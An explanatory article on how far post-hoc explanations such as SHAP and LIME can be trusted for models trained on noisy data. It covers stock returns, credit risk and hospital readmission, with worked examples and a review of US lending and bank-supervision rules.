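# Explaining predictions from noisy data: what finance and medicine require, and how far post-hoc explanations can be relied on

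## What makes a domain noisy, and what does a post-hoc explanation compute?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces after training. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to a prediction. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 25%, an attribution might assign 13 of those percentage points to late payments and 7 to heavy use of existing credit. Investors apply the same methods to forecasts of share returns, and hospitals apply them to estimates of how likely a discharged patient is to be readmitted soon.

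In all of these fields the inputs carry little information about the outcome. Two borrowers can have identical files, and one repays while the other defaults, but a model that uses only the files must give both the same risk. A model trained on such data also tends to fit chance patterns in the sample along with the real one. An attribution describes whatever the model has learned, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how noisy the data are and exactly what the method computes.

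### The ceiling on prediction

Write the outcome as y = f(x) + ε. Here x stands for the inputs, f(x) is the average outcome among cases with those inputs, and ε is the noise, the part of the outcome that the inputs leave unexplained. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the variances of the two parts:

SNR = Var(f(x)) / Var(ε)

The common yardstick for a forecast is R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecast explains. For a forecast g it equals 1 − E[(y − g(x))²] / Var(y). No forecast has a smaller expected squared error than f itself, and the error of f is just ε. Since Var(y) = Var(f(x)) + Var(ε), the best achievable value is

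R²max = 1 − Var(ε) / Var(y) = SNR / (1 + SNR)

A ratio of 1 therefore caps R-squared at 50%, and a ratio of 0.25 caps it at 20%. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) describe this cap in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* and simulate how close the lasso, a linear method that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero, comes to it. With 200 cases and 100 inputs, the lasso explained about 45% of the variance at a ratio of 1, but only 10%, half the cap, at a ratio of 0.25. In their experience, an R-squared of 50% is rare for noisy observational data, 20% is more typical, and 2% would be huge for financial returns.

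The gap between the attained R² and the ceiling is estimation error, and it can be large. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) derives a lower bound on the ceiling of (R² + L) / (1 + L), where R² is measured on new data and L is computed from the inputs alone. If a model scores zero and L is 0.25, at least 20% of the variance was predictable in principle. For US stock market returns, the paper estimates a bound of at least 20%, but reports an R² of only 1–2% for the best machine-learning models at a monthly horizon. The estimate depends on assumptions about the noise, for instance that it is independent from one period to the next. Still, a low R² may reflect a short history as well as noise.

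### Typical figures for returns, loans and hospitals

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), the reference point for individual stocks, the best neural network explained about 0.4% of the variance of monthly US returns. If no model could do better, the noise would have roughly 250 times the variance of the signal. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Peng and Wang, 2026) reports similarly small figures, between 0.09% and 0.33%, for several families of neural network on US stocks from 1987 to 2023. These are not strictly comparable with the older figure, because Peng and Wang first trimmed extreme forecasts and rescaled the rest. In *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026), language models applied to financial news without further training failed to beat simple baselines on short-term price moves.

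Such forecasts can still be very valuable. Peng and Wang's best family, with its R-squared of 0.33%, supported a strategy of buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the tenth with the lowest. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio, its average return above a safe asset divided by its volatility, was 2.07, which is very high. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) cites earlier work in which an R-squared of 1% was enough for meaningful gains from timing the market. The profit comes from a slight edge averaged over thousands of stocks and hundreds of months, but an attribution for one stock in one month doesn't benefit from that averaging.

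For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a model pretrained on large numbers of other tables, had the best average AUC, at 0.764. CatBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.750. The paper used AUC because it does not depend on the lender's approval cut-off. However, AUC does not measure whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets despite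 having the best average AUC.

An AUC in this range can go with a very low R-squared. Take a population in which the risk of default is exactly

0.05 + 0.10 × late + 0.04 × utilisation + 0.06 × late × utilisation

where "late" is 1 for a borrower with a recent late payment and 0 otherwise, and "utilisation" is 1 for a borrower who has drawn most of the available credit. The four kinds of borrower have risks of 5%, 9%, 15% and 25%. If all four are equally common, a lender who knew the formula perfectly would reach an AUC of 0.68 and an R-squared of 4.9%. Even in the riskiest group, three borrowers in four repay.

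Hospital outcomes look similar. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions*, a review of models for patients with chronic lung disease, reports a pooled AUC of 0.73 for readmission across four studies. *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, a review of models for patients who have had a narrowed heart artery opened, reports AUCs from 0.660 to 0.899, with a pooled value of 0.80. It rates every study as being at high risk of bias, so the highest AUCs deserve some suspicion.

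### Noisy outcomes, irrelevant inputs and bad measurements

Writers on explanation use "low signal-to-noise" for at least three problems, and a method that copes with one of them may fail on another.

Noise in the outcome is the problem that the ratio above measures. It limits what anyone can learn about which inputs matter, and not merely how well a model predicts. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017), a paper on linear models for weak signals, *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017)

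 rules out the goal of picking the correct variables, because that may be statistically impossible when the noise is high.

Irrelevant inputs are a separate problem from noise in the outcome. *ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for attribution methods in what it calls low signal-to-noise environments. Its default setting for numerical data has 100 irrelevant inputs but a label noise of only 0.01. In its simplest example, the outcome is the square of one input and all the others are irrelevant. By the ratio defined here, those data carry a strong signal, so a method's success on them is poor evidence that it would work on stock returns. The two problems do compound each other. In the simulations of *Autotune* (2025), a paper on tuning the lasso, no method achieved meaningful estimation with 750 inputs once the ratio fell below 0.66, where the ceiling on explained variance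 is still 40%.

Inputs may also be relevant but badly measured. Suppose default depends on a borrower's true financial strength θ, but the lender has only a score a = θ + v, where v is random error. In a simple regression, the error shrinks the slope on the score by the factor Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(v)). If the error varies as much as θ, the slope halves, and adding data on more borrowers does not restore it. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) reports this pattern in US credit scores. The scores' AUC was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants with low incomes. Training separate models for each group barely narrowed the gap. Much of it came from the credit files themselves, which often contained too little information, a problem a better algorithm cannot fix.

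### SHAP and the choice of reference data

SHAP is a family of methods that divide a prediction among the model's inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction for the reference data, which are the cases the method compares the applicant with.

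The calculation starts with a subset S of the inputs. The method keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the others from a reference case, and runs the model on the resulting hybrid. Averaging over all the reference cases gives the value v(S). The attribution for input i is then the average change in v when i joins a subset:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

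The sum runs over every subset S of the inputs that leaves out i, d is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With these weights, the sum is the average contribution of input i over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

In this example, the model is the default formula above, the applicant has both flags, and the reference case has neither. The model's outputs for the four combinations of flags are v(none) = 0.05, v(late) = 0.15, v(utilisation) = 0.09 and v(both) = 0.25. The late payment adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.16 if it enters second, when its contribution includes the interaction between the two flags. Its attribution is the average, 0.13. Utilisation adds 0.04 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters second, for an average of 0.07. The two attributions sum to 0.20, the difference between the applicant's 0.25 and the reference case's 0.05.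 The Shapley rule splits the interaction term of 0.06 equally between the flags by convention, not because of any fact about borrowers.

If the reference is instead a borrower who also has a late payment but low utilisation, the late payment no longer distinguishes the two people, so its attribution falls to zero and utilisation receives 0.10. With reference data split equally between the two kinds of borrower, the late payment receives 0.065 and utilisation 0.085. The order of importance has reversed, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed, and a lender's stated reasons for refusal could reverse with it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the reference data as part of the quantity SHAP estimates, not as a technical setting.

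An exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) subsets for each input, more than half a million with 20 inputs, so general-purpose software samples subsets and often samples the reference cases too. Different samples can give different answers. Hwang and colleagues used 100 reference cases, a common choice. The hybrids may also describe people who could not exist. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives the example of loan amount and monthly repayment, which move together in reality. SHAP in its usual form combines one borrower's loan amount with another's repayment and uses the model's response to that combination to calculate its attributions.

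### LIME, permutation importance and gradients

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. It generates many altered copies of the applicant, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model, usually one with few terms, to the weighted outputs, and the coefficients are the explanation. In the default example, an ordinary linear fit that weights the four possible borrowers equally gives coefficients of 0.13 for the late payment and 0.07 for utilisation. As the weight on the least similar borrower, the one with neither flag, falls towards zero, the coefficients rise towards 0.16 and 0.10. The explanation therefore depends on how the user defines similarity, much as a SHAP value depends on the reference data.

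Permutation importance describes a model's performance over a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. An analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one column of inputs among the cases, and measures the error again. The increase is that input's importance. Because the calculation uses actual outcomes, the increase is small when the signal is weak. If the best possible stock model had an R-squared of 0.4%, shuffling all its inputs together would raise the squared error from 99.6% of the variance of returns to 100.4%.

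Gradient methods suit neural networks, where software can compute the slope of the output, meaning how fast it changes as each input changes. Saliency, the simplest method, is that slope at the applicant's own values. Integrated gradients averages each input's slope along a straight path from a reference case to the applicant, then multiplies the average by the input's change along that path. DeepLift propagates differences from a reference back through the network's layers. Shi and colleagues group these methods with feature ablation, which needs no gradient because it replaces an input and measures the change in the output. Saliency is of no use for tree-based credit models, because their output changes in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

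The table gives the results for the same applicant, treating the flags as continuous where a method needs slopes.

| Method | Late payment | Utilisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference with neither flag | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Shapley values, reference with a late payment only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values, equal mix of the two references | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.15 |
| LIME-style linear fit, depending on the weights | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
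| Saliency | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, reference with neither flag | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

These rows are all correct. They differ because each method defines "contribution" differently, and the model here is a known formula with no noise.

### Four things people ask of an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, and every row of the table is faithful in its own sense. Data alignment instead requires an explanation to describe the real relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that the true risk is 0.05 + 0.10 × late + 0.10 × utilisation, with no interaction, and that the lender's model is still the formula used above. The model is then right about all borrowers except those with high utilisation and no late payment, to whom it assigns a risk of 9% instead of 15%. If such borrowers are rare, the two formulas will be almost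 equally accurate, and both belong to the Rashomon set, the models that predict about equally well on the same data. Yet the Shapley values for our applicant are 0.13 and 0.07 under the model and 0.10 each under the true formula, so an explanation here cannot be both faithful and aligned with the data.

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this. In their simulations, high predictive accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for the explanations to match the true relationships.

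Stability means that the explanation changes little when someone reruns the method, retrains the model or slightly alters the input. It is easy to achieve without either of the other two properties, since a program that attributed every refusal to late payments would be perfectly stable. Measurement error in the credit score would shrink its slope by about the same factor in every retraining on a large sample, so the score's attribution could be stable and faithful yet consistently understate the importance of financial strength. Instability does not prove that any single run is unfaithful. Two SHAP runs with different reference samples may each give the right answer for their own sample, but that does not help an applicant who receives only one of them.

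The last demand is justification, which means the explanation should give the person affected an adequate reason for the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. Our applicant, at 25%, would have qualified either without the late payment (9%) or with low utilisation (15%). Attributions of 0.13 and 0.07 show neither fact. They also don't establish that the late payment happened or that it is a fair reason for refusal. Conversely, a lender could cite a genuine late payment, which most people would accept as a good reason, when the model had relied on the applicant's postcode.

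## Why do practitioners in noisy domains want explanations when they can measure accuracy?

The main argument for explanation in noisy domains is that measured performance is itself uncertain when the signal is weak. It may take years of results to tell a useful forecast from a lucky one, so people also ask whether the model's reasons make sense. Shi and colleagues take this need for granted in their benchmark, writing that low-signal domains "demand high levels of explainability".

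### How long it takes to verify a weak forecast

Suppose a strategy earns an average of μ a year above a safe asset, with volatility σ. Its Sharpe ratio is μ/σ. After T years of independent returns, the standard error of the average is σ/√T, so the t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, is

t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers conventionally treat a t-statistic above 1.96 as evidence that the true average is not zero. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the strategy needs (1.96/0.5)² years of data to reach that threshold, or just over 15. Even after that long, a strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the measured ratio falls below the true one through luck about half the time. An 80% chance of passing takes about 31 years.

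| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 1.96 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.07 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The last row uses the ratio that Peng and Wang reported for their best family of neural networks. If a strategy really performs that well, two years of live trading will probably confirm it, so its owner has much less need for other evidence.

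The same calculation works for R-squared. With one predictor and n independent observations, t² is approximately n × R² / (1 − R²). At an R-squared of 0.4%, reaching t = 2 takes about 1,000 observations, which is 83 years of monthly returns on a single asset. Using many shares helps, but less than it would if they were independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If every pair among 1,000 shares had a correlation of 0.2, their average return would be as uncertain as the average of five independent shares. A strategy that buys some shares and sells others short cancels part of this common movement.

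Hospitals and lenders differ in how precisely they can measure a model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests a readmission model on 500 patients, 50 of whom return, and measures an AUC of 0.75. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.83, which covers both a mediocre model and a good one. For a lender that measures the same AUC on 100,000 loans with 5,000 defaults, the interval is about 0.74 to 0.76. Large lenders can therefore measure accuracy on past borrowers very precisely, so the main argument for explanations is weak in their case, and they must want explanations for other reasons.

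### Plausible reasons for noise

The argument also depends on sensible reasons being evidence of a real signal. They are evidence only if people find the reasons behind real patterns more convincing than the reasons behind chance patterns.

Suppose an investment firm tests 1,000 strategies on just over 15 years of data and keeps those with a t-statistic above 1.96. Fifty have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and the other 950 are worthless. About 25 of the good strategies pass, as do about 24 of the worthless ones, since 2.5% of those exceed 1.96 by luck. The firm then asks its analysts to discard any strategy whose explanation makes no economic sense. If the analysts accept 90% of the good strategies and 20% of the worthless ones, the share of good strategies among the survivors rises from about 51% to 83%. If they instead accept 80% of the worthless ones, it rises only to 54%, although the firm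 may feel far more confident.

In finance the second case is a serious possibility, because analysts can find a plausible story for almost any result. If a model links high company debt to high returns, an analyst can call the returns a reward for risk. If it links high debt to low returns, the analyst can point to the danger of bankruptcy. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from the professional body for investment analysts, warns that users often trust AI outputs uncritically, which leads to confirmation bias.

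A plausibility check is stronger when the analyst commits to an answer in advance. Suppose the analyst writes down the expected direction of five inputs' effects before seeing the model. If none of the inputs has a real effect, and each is equally likely to come out positive or negative, all five will match by chance only one time in 32. The check is much weaker if the team keeps searching until a model passes. Among 20 unrelated models of this kind, the chance that at least one matches on all five inputs is 47%, so choosing the one with the most sensible attributions is another way of overfitting the data.

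In Shi and colleagues' experiments, attribution methods identified the relevant inputs best when the model predicted well. If the same holds for markets, explanations will be least informative about the forecasts whose accuracy is most in doubt.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The standard example of a harmful pattern that accuracy figures failed to reveal comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each input a weight.

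The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger.

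The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

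More data would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better than one that did not. The case is therefore weak support for the argument from uncertain performance, but it shows that a model can be accurate on past patients and wrong for the decision at hand. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) compares two users of a pneumonia model with the same pattern. The model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the usual care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

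The researchers found the pattern by reading a different, simpler model and inferred that the networks shared it, so this was not a success for post-hoc explanation. They also needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics. A feature attribution might have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but someone would still have had to recognise that as dangerous.

### Changed conditions, disputes and responsibility

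Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and found other patterns that depended on hospital routine. For example, the model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model would lose that clue. Someone who knows that the model relies on it can anticipate the failure, whereas the problem would show up in accuracy figures only after the change.

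One such change occurred at a hospital in Southampton, England, around March 2022. The share of patients discharged with the lowest level of support rose and the share with the highest level fell, probably because discharge policy changed. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built for the hospital to predict how much support patients will need after they leave. The researchers noticed the change by plotting outcomes month by month, not by examining SHAP values. Explanations may help people foresee which changes would matter, but ordinary monitoring can show that a change has occurred.

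The people affected by a decision want explanations for a different reason, which is to find mistakes in their own cases. The applicant in the earlier lending example would have qualified without the late payment, so the refusal was a mistake if that payment belonged to someone else. To find that mistake, the applicant needs to know that the late payment counted against them, which the model's AUC on 100,000 other borrowers doesn't show. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal.

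Explanations also matter for deciding who is responsible for a bad decision. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, says supervisors want firms to explain important models so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firms accountable. Its example is an insurer whose opaque model underprices risks without anyone noticing. But responsibility does not always depend on a person understanding each output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

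### What banks, investors and clinicians want

Surveys show what financial firms do more clearly than why they do it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that used AI, 81% applied some method of explanation, and 64% used SHAP. Most AI users also measured performance, with 88% monitoring accuracy or similar metrics and 72% monitoring robustness and stability. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partially understood their AI technologies, mainly because they had bought models from outside suppliers.

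That problem persists in the next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), whose figures here come from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and the answers are their own assessments. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. For a bank in this position, an explanation method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs may be one of the few ways to examine what it has bought.

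Financial institutions want explanations partly to get permission to use their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which explainability was the AI issue that institutions raised most with their supervisors. Firms are wary of using models they don't understand, and they may miss useful applications as a result.

CFA Institute's report describes the explanations that people in different finance jobs need. Traders and portfolio managers want a quick, visual account of why their exposure to the wider economy has shifted. Risk teams want to know how a model behaves under stress, and developers want to find its faults. Retail customers want simple reasons they can act on. These are an analyst's judgements, not survey results, but the needs have little in common. A SHAP chart might help the portfolio manager, but the risk team would learn more by running the model on extreme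 scenarios.

In the Southampton study, the researchers wanted explanations to help clinicians understand a prediction and choose which data to review before making the final decision. The model had no access to free-text notes or to what clinicians learn by seeing the patient and talking to the family. If a clinician learns that a prediction rests heavily on arrival by ambulance, and knows that the patient came by ambulance only because they couldn't get a lift, the clinician has reason to give the prediction less weight. Clinicians could want explanations for this reason even if they had no doubts about the model's average accuracy. Trials are needed to show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

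### The case for validation instead

Some critics think much of this effort is misdirected. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that these treatments worked justified their use. On this view, theories about why something works are often wrong, and a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it may harm patients.

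Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods could not be trusted to explain a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing what the model detected there, and clinicians tend to assume it detected what they would have looked for themselves. They accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model as a whole, but for assurance about its use on patients they recommended thorough validation, including tests on data from other places.

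In the pneumonia case, validation on held-out records would have favoured the dangerous model, and so would validation on another hospital's records if that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care. A defender of validation can answer that the right test is a trial in which the model influences who is admitted, which is closer to how medicine tests drugs. But such a trial could have exposed the error by sending asthmatics home, and the researchers rejected the networks because they feared harming patients in a trial. Reading a model beforehand can make a trial safer, though the trial is still needed.

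Validation is slow or imprecise where the signal is weakest, which is another argument for wanting explanations, but it does not make them more reliable. If 15 years of returns are not enough to show whether a strategy works, an attribution computed from a model trained on the same 15 years adds no new data. New information has to come from elsewhere, such as an economist's prediction made in advance or a doctor's knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

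Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise for finance. Supervisors could allow complex models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the firm has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit their use to certain types of risk or set a floor under the results. The compromise depends on showing that the complex model performs better, which is much easier for a lender with 100,000 completed loans than for a fund with five years of returns.

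## What do the rules require of lenders, banks and hospitals?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Most other rules on explaining models are newer and less exact, and some concern explanations for bank supervisors or clinicians rather than for the person affected. None of the main rules requires SHAP, LIME or any other particular method.

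### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, implements the Act through Regulation B, whose section 1002.9 covers adverse action notices. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application fell short of internal standards.

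The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The interpretation gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

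This rule requires explanations to be faithful to the model, but it doesn't require data alignment. If a model had picked up a chance pattern linking old cars to default, the lender would have to cite the car's age, whether or not old cars actually have anything to do with default. A notice may also simply say "length of residence", without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

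Lenders have some freedom in how they choose the reasons. One approved method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

The two averages amount to different reference data, so they can produce different notices. The applicant in the earlier example has a late payment, high utilisation and a predicted risk of 25%. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, the borrowers who only just pass are those with a late payment but low utilisation, at 15%. Compared with them, the applicant has Shapley values of 0 for the late payment and 0.10 for utilisation, so the notice would give utilisation as the only reason. If the applicant is instead compared with all applicants, and the four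 kinds are equally common, the values are about 0.07 for the late payment and 0.04 for utilisation, so the notice would list the late payment first. If the late payment was someone else's, only the second notice would alert the applicant to the mistake.

The approved methods suit a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points and adds them up. A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so a lender must choose an attribution method before applying the approved methods to it. The interpretation does not cover that choice.

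If an applicant passes the model's test but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons in the notice must come from the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's model, and disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B. A refused borrower's rights under the Act also depend on how the lender obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. It also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies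 in unfair lending.

### Two withdrawn circulars and a narrower Regulation B

The CFPB once explained how these requirements apply to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague or missing reason by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In a footnote, it described post-hoc explanations as approximations of a model and said that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

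The second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if none of those reasons was accurate and specific. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but has said it will not rely on the documents while it reviews them.

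The legal change is limited because the circulars interpreted Regulation B, which still applies and still requires lenders to give accurate reasons. The CFPB's appendix of sample forms still contains the 2023 circular's main point, that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the list. Losing the footnote on validation matters more, because Regulation B does not mention post-hoc explanations or how a lender should check them.

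Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. In the same notice, the agency said it was reducing its enforcement to what statute requires, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments removed the "effects test", also called disparate impact, under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair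 Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

None of these amendments concerns the notice, so a refused applicant is still entitled to accurate reasons, but the amendments may affect what the applicant can do with those reasons. Suppose a notice reveals that the model relied on the applicant's college, and this factor hurts Black applicants more than white ones. Without the effects test, the decision would be harder to challenge under federal law unless someone could show that the lender intended to discriminate.

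### Enforcement cases

Few public cases deal with inaccurate reasons, and the best-known one had little to do with algorithms. In November 2023 the CFPB found that Citibank had discriminated against credit card applicants of Armenian national origin, whom staff singled out by surname, and had failed to give them accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Citibank, N.A.* page records a penalty of $24.5 million and $1.4 million in compensation. The CFPB ended its agreement with Citibank early, on 16 October 2025, after the bank had paid the penalty (CFPB, 2025).

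The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) is more relevant to machine learning. It summarizes what the agency's examiners found at lenders that used AI in credit scoring, and it came out in January, four months before the agency withdrew the circulars. Examiners told lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick the principal reasons.

A Massachusetts case shows how inaccurate reasons can arise. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million in a settlement, but denied the allegations. According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's staff chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu when they refused an applicant. At various times, the menu omitted educational factors that the models used, such as the type of degree, the school's rank and the average default rate of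 its former students. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, staff picked another one.

Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this model sometimes produced no specific reason, and that an employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without any insight into that model. A faithful attribution might have helped the employee, but the menu would still have had no entry for some of the factors.

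The state brought the case under its own consumer protection law but treated the inaccurate notices as violations of the federal Act and Regulation B. So state officials can enforce the accuracy requirement even when the federal agency chooses not to.

### Colorado's new disclosure law

Colorado has added duties separate from giving reasons for a decision. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If they use AI to refuse a loan or a new account, they must also show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct errors. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

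Access to the data would help the applicant with the mistaken late payment, whichever reference data the lender had used. It also avoids the instability of attributions, because rerunning SHAP doesn't change the inputs. But an applicant who receives several hundred data fields may not know which ones are worth disputing, whereas a notice with four principal reasons at least shows where to look.

### Bank supervisors and model risk

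Bank supervisors want banks to understand and test their models, a process they call model risk management. In the United States, the governing text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank supervisors issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had followed since 2011.

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. A bank assesses a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. It also compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, and monitors the model in use. The guidance covers explanation under conceptual soundness. The bank may need to evaluate the theory behind some models, but for others the guidance says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

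This gives explanation a modest role, since a bank could examine a complex credit model with SHAP or compare it with a simpler model without computing any attributions. The text also sets no standard for interpretability measures, so a bank that ran SHAP twice and got different rankings would have to decide for itself whether that was evidence against the model, the method or neither.

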